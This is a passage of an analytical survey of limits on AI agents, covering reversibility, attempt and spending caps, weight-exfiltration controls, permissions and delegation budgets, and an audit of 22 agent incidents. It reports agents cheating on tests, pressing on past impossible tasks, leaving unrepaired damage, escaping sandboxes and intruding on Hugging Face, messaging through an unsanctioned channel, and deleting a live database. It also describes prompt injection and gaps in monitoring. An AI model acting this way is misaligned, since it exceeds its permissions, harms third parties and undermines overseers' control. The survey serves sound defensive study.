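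Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The gate raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1, but the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the shop tasks, the score of one of those two fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges in the shop, which customers may legitimately request.

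The search for an undo may not explain any of the airline gains. In one variant, the gate accepted only exact inverses. The airline list contains none, so the gate refused almost every change, yet the tested model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. A weak agent may do better when it makes fewer changes. The task score doesn't measure harm, and the gate never carries out the undo sequences it finds, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would work.

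In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider users who change their minds in the middle of a task. They argue that the reversibility of an agent's past actions limits its flexibility, because even a better planner can't unsend an email or take back a settled payment. The formal version of this claim follows directly from how they define their four classes, which resemble Waghmare and Sufi's without R3. It implies that improving the model can't reduce the loss from an irreversible action already taken. A better planner could still postpone such actions until the user is sure, and Zhai and colleagues recommend arranging work that way.

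They also propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's available tools that have no effect or an exact inverse. The ratio is easy to calculate but would make a poor safety limit. An agent with 19 harmless tools and one that wires money scores 0.95, regardless of how much money it can wire.

The rollback rule finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly reversed, undoes everything from that action on, and keeps the earlier work. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, which compared seven ways of responding to a change, the rule discarded an average of 0.78 steps per run, while restarting from scratch discarded 11.41. An AI judge rated the results of the two methods about equally. The rule's figure is low partly because the change always came right after the first action it contradicted. In a separate test with a scripted agent, when the change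 came very late, the rule discarded 2.1 steps and a restart discarded 7.7.

### Whether agents repair their own mistakes

The ability to undo an action helps only if someone uses it. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made during ordinary test tasks and had 12 models resume work just after each one. The researchers had found a working fix for 57 of the mistakes and proved that 15 could not be fixed. They could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable.

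The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16 percent of its runs without help and in 27 percent with a repair plan. Full recovery meant correcting the mistake, finishing the task and, if there was a user, telling them what had happened. Even when a fix was known to exist and the model had a plan, the best rate was 54 percent. For most models, learning that they had made a mistake, or even where it was, made almost no difference.

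An agent can finish a task without repairing the damage it caused. In one set of tasks, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original mistake in place, including a duplicate payment in some runs. Dokme and colleagues also traced 30 runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. They could identify the exact moment in nine runs, and each time it was the mistaken action itself, so better recovery skills would not have helped. In another 14 runs, the mistake was still fixable when the run ended.

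### Disclosure, and harm before the undo

Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), which proposes safety checks for agents' tools, lists sent emails, public posts and cryptocurrency transactions as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message.

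The stricter view is right when the harm lies in what the recipient learns. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't make someone forget a password or a medical diagnosis, and deleting the message doesn't delete any copies the recipient has made. This is why exact restoration requires that no outsider has seen the change, and why relative reachability, the penalty on making states harder to reach, wouldn't penalize a leak unless the designer's description of the world included what other people know.

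Reversible actions can do serious harm too, because an undo takes effect only after the harm has begun. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs a routine software update from a server that attackers have taken over. The update makes the computer join an attack on other people's systems. Restoring the computer from a backup removes the malicious software, but the attack traffic has already reached its targets.

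The damage can also happen entirely inside one organization. If an agent locks a hospital out of its records for an hour, every record may be restored intact, but too late to help a patient. Waghmare and Sufi partly allow for this by placing changes to access and availability in R3, which requires approval each time. They also say that reversibility should not replace a judgment of how severe an action's effects could be. The harm in such cases grows the longer someone takes to notice and reverse the problem, and an agent that keeps working in the meantime may make further changes that depend on the first.

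## Limits on speed, attempts and spending

When a mistake gets worse until someone notices it, an operator can reduce the damage by limiting how much the agent does in the meantime. A rate limit caps actions, requests or data per unit of time. An attempt cap limits how many times the agent can try a task. A spending cap limits the money or paid computing time it may use.

A rate limit works by giving people time to react. Suppose an agent may delete at most ten files a minute and its operator takes half an hour to notice a fault. The agent can then wrongly delete at most 300 files. More generally, the damage $D$ is at most

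$$D \le r\,T\,d ,$$

where $r$ is the permitted rate, $T$ is the time until someone stops the agent, and $d$ is the most harm one action can do. The rate limit controls only $r$. If nobody notices for 30 days, the same agent can delete 432,000 files.

Attempt and spending caps limit a total, as a limit on a robot arm's energy does, so a slow response doesn't raise the maximum. A speed limit is more like a limit on the arm's power, because it caps only the rate. The table shows what each cap misses.

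| Cap | Slow accumulation | Many copies of the agent | One high-leverage action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Gets past, if nobody is watching | Gets past, unless all copies share one limit | Gets past |
| Attempt cap | Stopped within one task, but a new task brings new attempts | Gets past, unless all copies share one cap | Gets past, if it succeeds on an early attempt |
| Spending cap | Stopped, unless the allowance renews | Stopped, if all copies draw on one account | Stopped only if the harm consists of spending |

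### Attempts as a source of risk

An agent that fails at a task may try again in a way that its operator never approved. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models how this risk grows with the number of attempts. Each attempt has one of four results:

- The agent completes the task within its approved scope.
- It stops safely, by reporting that the task is impossible or by asking a person for help.
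- It causes an effect outside its approved scope.
- None of these happens, and it tries again.

A run ends when the agent finishes, gives up or causes an out-of-scope effect, so only one of these can happen in a run.

The chance of an out-of-scope effect on any attempt is

$$e = a\,b ,$$

where $a$ is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and $b$ is the chance that the environment allows it. If the agent tries on one attempt in 50 and the environment lets one try in 20 succeed, $e$ is 0.001. A blocked try doesn't end the run.

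Research that records blocked attempts can separate how often an agent attempts prohibited actions from how often it succeeds. Yu, Carroll and Bentley, whose results Bouke cites, found that one model attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs but carried them out in only 41 percent. A test that recorded only completed violations would have missed half of the runs in which the model made an attempt.

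Now let $h$ be the total chance that an attempt ends the run in any way. The run reaches attempt $t$ with probability $(1-h)^{t-1}$. Adding up the chance of an out-of-scope effect over $K$ attempts gives

$$F(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} e\,(1-h)^{t-1} = \frac{e}{h}\bigl[1-(1-h)^K\bigr].$$

With no cap, the probability approaches $e/h$. If the operator will accept a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is less than $e/h$, the largest safe attempt cap is

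$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon h/e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $e/h$, the operator needs no cap.

Take an invented agent with $e = 0.001$ and $h = 0.1$, and a tolerance of 0.5 percent:

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1-0.005 \times 0.1/0.001)}{\ln 0.9} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 6.58 \rfloor = 6 .$$

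Six attempts give a probability of 0.47 percent, and a seventh would raise it to 0.52 percent.

The cap also prevents the agent from finishing some of its work. Suppose the total of 0.1 consists of a 0.09 chance of success, a 0.009 chance of stopping safely and the 0.001 chance of an out-of-scope effect. If the task is impossible, the chance of success falls to zero, and the table assumes the other two stay the same.

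| Outcome | No cap | Six attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Possible task: the agent finishes it | 90% | 42% |
| Possible task: out-of-scope effect | 1% | 0.47% |
| Impossible task: out-of-scope effect | 10% | 0.59% |

On the possible task, the cap reduces success and harm by the same proportion, because both build up over the same attempts. The cap is much more useful on the impossible task, where success can't end the run and an uncapped agent continues until it gives up or does something out of scope.

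Real agents often keep going when they should stop. Bouke cites FeasiGen, a test that removes a tool the task needs. Nine models wrongly carried on in 23.5 to 73.9 percent of cases. Further attempts can also undo a correct decision to stop. In HopRefusalBench, a test of AI search agents, more searching overturned 20.4 to 67.3 percent of initially correct refusals.

Making it easier for an agent to stop is an alternative to capping its attempts. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. Letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person lowered its cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent. Bouke cautions that this doesn't show why cheating fell. The model may have stopped before it would have cheated, or having the option may have made it less inclined to cheat.

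Reducing $b$ can also do more than a cap. If better isolation halved $b$ in the invented example while $h$ stayed at 0.1, $e/h$ would be exactly 0.5 percent. The operator could then remove the cap and stay within the tolerance.

### A hundred agents under one cap

The cap of six attempts keeps one agent within the tolerance. With a hundred independent agents, each under the same cap, the chance of at least one out-of-scope effect is $1-(1-0.00469)^{100}$, or about 37 percent, by the earlier formula for many independent actions. Reducing the cap to one attempt each would still leave a 9.5 percent chance. To keep the whole group within 0.5 percent, the operator could allow only five attempts in total across all hundred agents, or keep six attempts each and make the environment about 90 times less likely to allow an out-of-scope action.

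Restarting an agent has the same effect as adding another copy if each restart resets its allowance. A cap on one run therefore does little to limit an organization's total risk unless the organization also limits the number of runs.

The 37 percent figure assumes that the agents' outcomes are independent, but agents that use the same model, work on similar tasks or share an environment may fail together. Without independence, the probability could range from 0.47 percent, if either all hundred agents cause an effect or none do, to about 47 percent, if at most one does. Agents that share what they find may also change one another's chances of finishing, stopping or breaking the rules, and Bouke gives no general formula for this.

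### When the chances change

The formula for $K_{\max}$ assumes that $e$ and $h$ stay the same across attempts. But an agent that has exhausted the approved methods may become more likely to try unapproved ones. Suppose the chance of an out-of-scope effect is 0.001 on the first attempt and rises by 0.001 with each further attempt, while $h$ remains 0.1. Six attempts would then carry a 1.5 percent risk, three times the tolerance, and the largest safe cap would be two attempts.

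The cap may change an agent's behavior. An agent that knows it has one attempt left might take a shortcut it would otherwise avoid, or it might ask for help sooner. Chances measured under a cap of 20 attempts therefore might not apply under a cap of six. Bouke proposes testing this by running the same tasks with the cap hidden from the agent and with it disclosed.

These chances are also largely unmeasured. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations, and none recorded everything needed to estimate them. In 79 of the evaluations, the published results did not separate running out of attempts from other failures. The formula shows an operator which quantities matter, but the operator cannot yet look up their values for a particular agent the way an engineer can look up the force limit for contact with a person's face.

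### Limits on outgoing data

The closest match to a physical limit protects the files that make up a large AI model. These files contain the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The weights of a leading model take up a terabyte (a million megabytes) or more. Anyone who copies them over a network has to send all that data out, so a cap on outgoing data sets a minimum time for the theft:

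$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{size of the file}}{\text{permitted rate}} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{MB}}{1\ \text{MB/s}} = 1{,}000{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}.$$

This formula uses the size of the file, much as the robot formula uses the arm's mass, and the thief can compress the file only so far. The cap also works whatever the thief intends, even if the thief is an AI agent inside the developer's own systems.

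Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other security measures. The company expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. To set up the limits, staff also had to work out what data was leaving and why, which helped them detect attacks.

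Anthropic still listed the controls in its February 2026 risk report, where it said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate how much the controls would delay a theft. The controls are part of a security standard that is not meant to stop government hackers who specifically target the company, or employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

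A company can't set the cap below the traffic its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. An attacker who took over the whole connection could therefore steal the model in about a day. The theft would take longer in practice, because the attacker would have to leave most of the connection to customers or risk being noticed.

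Compressing the text that customers receive would allow a lower cap. Rinberg and colleagues used a small language model to predict each next word fragment, so the system sends very little data when the prediction is good. With add-ons trained for particular subjects, this reduced samples of real chatbot conversations to about 9 percent of their original size. If all traffic shrank that much and the cap were lowered to match, copying out a one-terabyte model would take at least 11 days instead of one.

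A more extreme method needs to send only ten bits out of the secure system. A weaker model outside drafts an answer, asks the protected model ten yes-or-no questions about it and then revises the draft. On harder sets of test problems, this corrected between 7 and 38 percent of the answers that the weaker model had got wrong alone. The researchers say the method isn't ready for production.

None of this protects small secrets, because a rate that is slow for a terabyte is very fast for a password.

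| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| A large model's weights | 1 TB | 11.6 days |
| A large adapter, a file that customizes an existing model | 200 MB | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| A small adapter | 10 MB | 10 seconds |
| A password | 20 bytes | 0.00002 seconds |

A small team's cap on outgoing data could be much lower than a large company's, but it still wouldn't do much to stop an adapter from being sent out. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a team of about 20 people sends out roughly 0.7 GB a day in ordinary AI use. At that rate, sending out a 10 MB adapter would take about 20 minutes, and a 200 MB one would take less than eight hours.

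Small secrets need a different limit, one that restricts what a thief can do with them. Anthropic requires a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts, and its systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. These measures work for credentials because the company controls the systems that accept them, but they don't limit what a thief can do with a leaked medical record.

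### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock markets have far more experience than AI developers with limiting fast software. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule for firms that send orders to exchanges. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires each firm to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

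The rule therefore combines limits on single actions, short bursts of actions and the running total. The firm, not its customer, must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. This is similar to keeping an agent's spending cap where the agent can't change it.

On August 1, 2012, a large trading firm called Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software had no working limit of this kind. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

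Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. When the firm installed new code on the router's eight servers, a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a trading function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the missed server, the setting switched the old function back on.

That function originally counted the shares it bought or sold so it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. When the function ran again in 2012, it kept sending orders without checking whether the original order had already been filled.

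In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and owing about $3.15 billion of stock it had sold short.

The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block an order. By the end, the positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. If they built up evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second, so an automatic block could have prevented almost all of the loss.

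Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a monitoring screen. The screen sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so its users had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong. In Bouke's model, a monitor raises the total ending chance, $h$, only if it can stop a run, and Knight's screen could not.

Engineers then made the loss worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

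A limit on the size of each order would probably not have helped, because the damage came from the number of orders. The SEC (2013) suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An operator could similarly compare an AI agent's actions with the request it was given and, for example, pause the agent if a request to answer 212 customers leads to thousands of emails.

The case also shows that a rule doesn't ensure that firms follow it properly. The market access rule had been in force for a year, and Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied. Knight had checked that its existing controls worked as intended but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its settlement, which included a $12 million penalty, was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

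### Whether trading halts help

Exchanges also use a cap that stops all traders at once. When US share prices fall by 7 percent, a market-wide circuit breaker halts trading for 15 minutes so that people can assess what is happening. This happened four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

One objection is that a halt may cause the panic it is meant to prevent. Traders who expect the market to close may hurry to sell first, which pushes prices toward the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a theoretical paper that predicts this effect and sharper price swings as prices near the threshold.

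The evidence from March 2020 on the magnet effect is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices fell faster as they neared the threshold for a halt. But *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, a study of individual trades and quotes, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. Bad news about the pandemic could have made prices fall faster, so the acceleration alone doesn't show that the approaching halts caused it.

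The results after trading resumed are somewhat more favorable. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* reports that returns stabilized, trading costs fell and selling pressure eased. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds larger price swings and wider gaps between buying and selling prices immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen furthest. It concludes that the halts helped stabilize the market overall. On three of the four days, prices stayed near the 7 percent threshold for most of the rest of the session, though on March 16 they later fell almost twice as far.

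Four halts in one month are too few to settle the question, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them. According to a BloombergQuint explainer, academic studies generally describe circuit breakers as prudent but offer little evidence that they reduce volatility after trading resumes. The case for halts is therefore weaker than the case for automatic limits inside a trading firm. Knight's orders came from a fault, so blocking them would have removed the cause of the loss, whereas a market-wide halt only postpones orders that people have reasons to place.

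The same distinction applies to AI agents. Pausing an agent stuck in a loop prevents harm if someone fixes the fault before restarting it. An agent pursuing a harmful plan can carry on after the pause if nobody discovers the plan in the meantime.

### Budgets for AI agents

Recent designs for AI agents combine several of these caps. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe nested layers of containment that add rate limits and spending caps to restrictions on files and networks. They say the main difficulty is finding the tightest restrictions that still let the agent do its job.

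Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes similar protections for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers. One danger the paper lists is an agent that keeps restarting a service to try to repair it, or that starts so many processes that it exhausts its budget. The design limits how fast the agent can act and how much it can spend in total, and automatic circuit breakers can stop the agent.

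A single command could also shut down a company's main service by reducing the number of running copies to zero. No rate limit would prevent that, so the design includes a separate rule that rejects the command whenever it comes from an agent. The system that carries out the commands enforces this rule, so it still works if the agent steals a credential and bypasses the usual checks. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works.

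A computing budget set in dollars limits spending more reliably than it limits what the agent does. In an example from Huang and Zhou, a quick answer to a query costs $0.0015 and an answer with extended reasoning costs $0.19. A budget of $1,000 a day would pay for about 5,300 extended-reasoning answers or 667,000 quick ones. If prices fall and the budget stays the same, the agent can do more each day even though no one decided to allow it. An operator who wants to limit the agent's actions therefore has to track the number of actions as well as the spending.

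Payments need more than one limit. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $200 at a time. With no other cap, it could make a thousand purchases of $199 and spend $199,000. A $500 daily limit would slow it down, but it could still spend about $15,000 in a month. A monthly cap of $2,000 would limit the total, provided every copy of the agent shares it.

The cap also has to count money as soon as the agent commits it. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but according to the SEC, these did not count unfilled orders that the firm had already sent. The same gap could let a purchasing agent overspend by accident. If it has $1,000 left and sends ten $900 orders before the first payment clears, a system that checks only the current balance would approve all ten. Reserving $900 when the agent places the first order would block the other nine.

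## Sandboxes, permissions and the incident record

A purchasing agent that stays within its budget can still delete the company's order history if its account has permission to. Preventing that requires limiting what the agent can access or change. Operators usually run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems, and then choose which permissions to give it outside the sandbox.

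### How operators limit reach

Podala Narasimha's design for agents that manage software on Kubernetes combines the usual kinds of limit:

- Code that the agent writes runs separately from the host machine's operating system and cannot change system files. The operator discards this environment after each session.
- The agent can connect only to a short list of named addresses, such as the service that runs the model. The code it writes usually gets no outside connection at all.
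- Credentials expire quickly. When the agent acts for a user, a service accepts only requests that both the agent and the user have permission to make.
- The agent cannot delete a running service. It can only propose the deletion for a person to review.

The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. Attackers can gain control through prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a log entry or a support ticket. Podala Narasimha adopts the rule of thumb that such an attack usually does serious harm only if one session combines three things: untrusted material, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. Removing any one of them sharply limits the damage. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails might keep its access to private files but lose the ability to send or change anything.

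*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 ask for approval during a task, and 14 accept written rules. None of the 21 relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe.

Written rules are the weakest of these limits, because the agent itself usually interprets them. Bouke cites *The Missing Boundary*, a study in which agents went out of scope in 62 percent of runs when their instructions stated the limits poorly. After the researchers restored the original wording, none did, even though the forbidden tools still worked. The rate was 87 percent when an automatic summary of a long session left the limits out, an omission that would not affect permissions enforced by the operating system.

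Approval requests are stronger in principle, but they tire people. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of requests, and they compare this to web browsers, where users clicked through more than 90 percent of security warnings. Many products offer an "always allow" button, which reduces interruptions by permanently widening the agent's permissions. Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way to narrow them again.

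### A short list of permitted acts

A medical pilot program in Utah limits an AI system much more tightly and sets out in advance how oversight will loosen. With state approval, Nolla Health's system began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit on October 5, 2026. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

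The list limits the harm from any single mistake, however the system reaches its decision. The stages depend on results from earlier patients, which can reveal only fairly common errors. If the system made a serious error with 3 percent of patients, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in the first 100. An error rate of 0.6 percent would have the same chance of going unseen in the first 500. The list therefore matters more as the physician's review loosens.

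### Permissions that shrink with delegation

A short list of permissions is harder to maintain when an agent passes work to subagents. In the subagent argument against impact penalties, an agent makes a helper whose powers are not counted in the agent's own score. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) limits the helper's permissions instead. A gateway outside the model checks every action and gives each subagent only the permissions that its parent already has and its own role requires.

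Each resource $r$ also has a harm score between 0 and 1, written $\text{blast}(r)$, and each agent has a harm budget. The resources that agent $i$ can still reach are

$$\text{reach}_i = R_i \cap \{\,r : \text{blast}(r) \le \beta_i - c_i\,\},$$

where $R_i$ is the set of resources its permissions cover, $\beta_i$ is its budget ceiling, and $c_i$ is the amount that it and the agents above it have already spent.

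Muruaga proves that a subagent's reach always lies inside its parent's. The subagent's permissions are a subset of the parent's, its ceiling is no higher, and it inherits everything the parent has spent, so neither part of the formula can grow.

The table applies this to Muruaga's illustrative scores, using the paper's default rule that each delegation lowers the ceiling by 30 percent. It assumes that the first agent has a ceiling of 0.9, that no agent has spent anything yet, and that all four have permission for every resource listed.

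| Resource | Harm score | First agent (0.90) | Its subagent (0.63) | Third agent (0.44) | Fourth agent (0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production database | 0.88 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Email to outsiders | 0.78 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Customer record | 0.72 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared team document | 0.40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calendar entry | 0.14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The organization assigns the scores. By default, 40 percent of a score reflects how many people and systems the resource affects, 40 percent how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20 percent how sensitive the data is. The proof requires only that the scores stay the same along the chain, so it would hold even if they were badly wrong. If someone gave the production database a score of 0.1 by mistake, all four agents in the table could reach it. The theorem guarantees that reach does not grow, but the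 organization has to make sure that the first agent's reach is acceptable.

The theorem also covers only a single chain of delegation. Ten subagents of the same parent cannot reach anything the parent could not, but the theorem limits their total harm only if they all draw on one shared budget.

Muruaga's second theorem covers combinations of actions. An agent allowed to read confidential files and to email outsiders could leak the files without exceeding either permission. The organization therefore lists pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session, and the gateway blocks any action that would complete a pair. Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can then produce a prohibited outcome. The proof assumes that every such outcome requires at least one listed pair, that the gateway checks actions one at a time, and that the list stays fixed during the session.

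In a test of 544 attempted data thefts, the full list blocked every attempt, but removing a single pair from the list let 39.9 percent succeed.

Muruaga also simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's chosen action after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack.

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|
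| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Making other unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the task itself, such as creating a calendar event. The gateway does not check whether the details of a permitted action are harmless. In a separate set of 510 attacks that needed only one permitted action, 60.4 percent succeeded. The checks also reduced the share of tasks completed across 949 test cases by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points with simulated human approval of high-impact actions. All of these tests used artificial benchmarks.

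An organization can run such a gateway only for agents that it controls. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings: one organization governs every agent, several organizations share agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. In each successive setting, the organization that deploys an agent can apply fewer of the available controls. Muruaga's theorem fits the first setting best because it needs one consistent set of scores and a running record of what each agent has spent. Two companies whose agents trade with each other would have to agree on both.

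### A limit on combined powers

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, limits how widely one agent's powers may spread across an organization. The method arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and teams. The distance between two powers is

$$d(a,b) = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. The factor $F$ runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the data. An agent meets the limit if no two of its powers are farther apart than a maximum that the company sets.

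In Parisel's example, the maximum is 0.5 and $F$ is 1.75 for all the resources below.

| Two powers | Smallest shared unit | Distance | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of two finance teams | Finance department | 0.055 | Yes |
| A finance record and an engineering record | Operations division | 0.219 | Yes |
| An audit record and a legal record | Whole company | 0.875 | No |

An agent's powers include those of other agents it can influence, for instance by writing to a queue that another agent reads. One agent in the example works only within finance, so its own powers span 0.055, but it can influence an engineering agent, which raises its span to 0.219. Parisel also requires the company to authorize each such influence explicitly, and flags arrangements in which one agent can approve access that another then uses.

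Parisel proves that the distances are consistent with each other, meaning that for any three resources, no distance exceeds the larger of the other two. Parisel also proves that counting weaker influences as well never clears a group of agents that the analysis has already flagged. Neither result shows that an agent within the limit is harmless. Parisel presents the method as a way to find arrangements that need human review.

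The company supplies the tree, the sensitivity labels and the maximum distance, so the score depends partly on its organization chart. Placing two divisions under a new shared parent would cut the distance between their resources to a quarter, even if the agent's abilities stayed the same. Two powers over the same resource have a distance of zero, so being able to both read and delete a company's only customer database adds nothing to an agent's score. Parisel acknowledges this and leaves measuring each operation's severity to future work. The labels also don't cover financial loss, physical safety or whether people can still use a system.

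### Twenty-two incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production data during a development task. Muruaga's harm budget would have stopped it only if the organization had scored the database above the agent's remaining budget. Denying the agent write access to live data during development would have prevented the deletion without any score. Recovering from such a deletion depends on having a copy that the agent cannot also delete.

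The Replit case is one of 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, which covers January 2025 to late September 2026. The audit includes public cases in which a language-model agent caused or attempted an effect outside its approved scope, if the developer, an evaluator or a government body published its own account.

| Finding | Incidents, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The environment allowed an out-of-scope effect | 20 |
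| An environment meant to be isolated had open network access | 19 |
| The agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help | 13 |
| Several agents took part | 7 |
| The agent could not complete its task within the approved scope | 6 |
| The incident happened in ordinary use, outside testing and training | 1 |

In the two cases without an outside effect, researchers had designed the experiment so that any effect would stay inside the sandbox.

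Agents sometimes stopped, or tried to. Google's Gemini broke off each of its three intrusions after detecting that it had reached a real system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error made the command fail, and it tried to quit seven more times. An operator who wants an agent to stop at the limit of its permissions therefore has to give it a working way to do so.

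Impossible tasks seem to make trouble more likely. In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a channel that nobody had set up for that purpose. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those tasks accounted for 93 percent of the ones discussed there. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

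This ratio compares tasks and says nothing about how often any single attempt went out of scope.

### OpenAI's pauses and the limits that followed

That incident led OpenAI to change its limits twice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the incident in general terms. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, models got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data, and nobody had told the agents to target it. According to Bouke, about 1,200 agents used the message channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

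In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it introduced new monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the run if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A run could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection.

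OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made since the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out stricter limits. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

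Removing the connection directly limits what an agent can reach, while the halt system only reduces how long it can act after a stop order. The time before that order may matter far more. Bouke's audit includes an OpenAI agent that reached an Australian government statistics portal on June 18, 2026. OpenAI detected this on August 11, 54 days later, and disclosed it on September 24. The company now relies on monitors that automatically stop a training job if it accesses the internet, so the delay depends on whether they detect the connection.

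EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, having concluded that isolated environments could not by themselves contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, also calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

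### What incident reports leave out

People usually write an incident report because something got through, so the audit's count of 20 out of 22 does not mean that sandboxes fail 91 percent of the time. Suppose one sandbox blocks 999 of every 1,000 out-of-scope attempts and another blocks none. If their operators reported only successful attempts, both records would show the environment allowing the effect every time.

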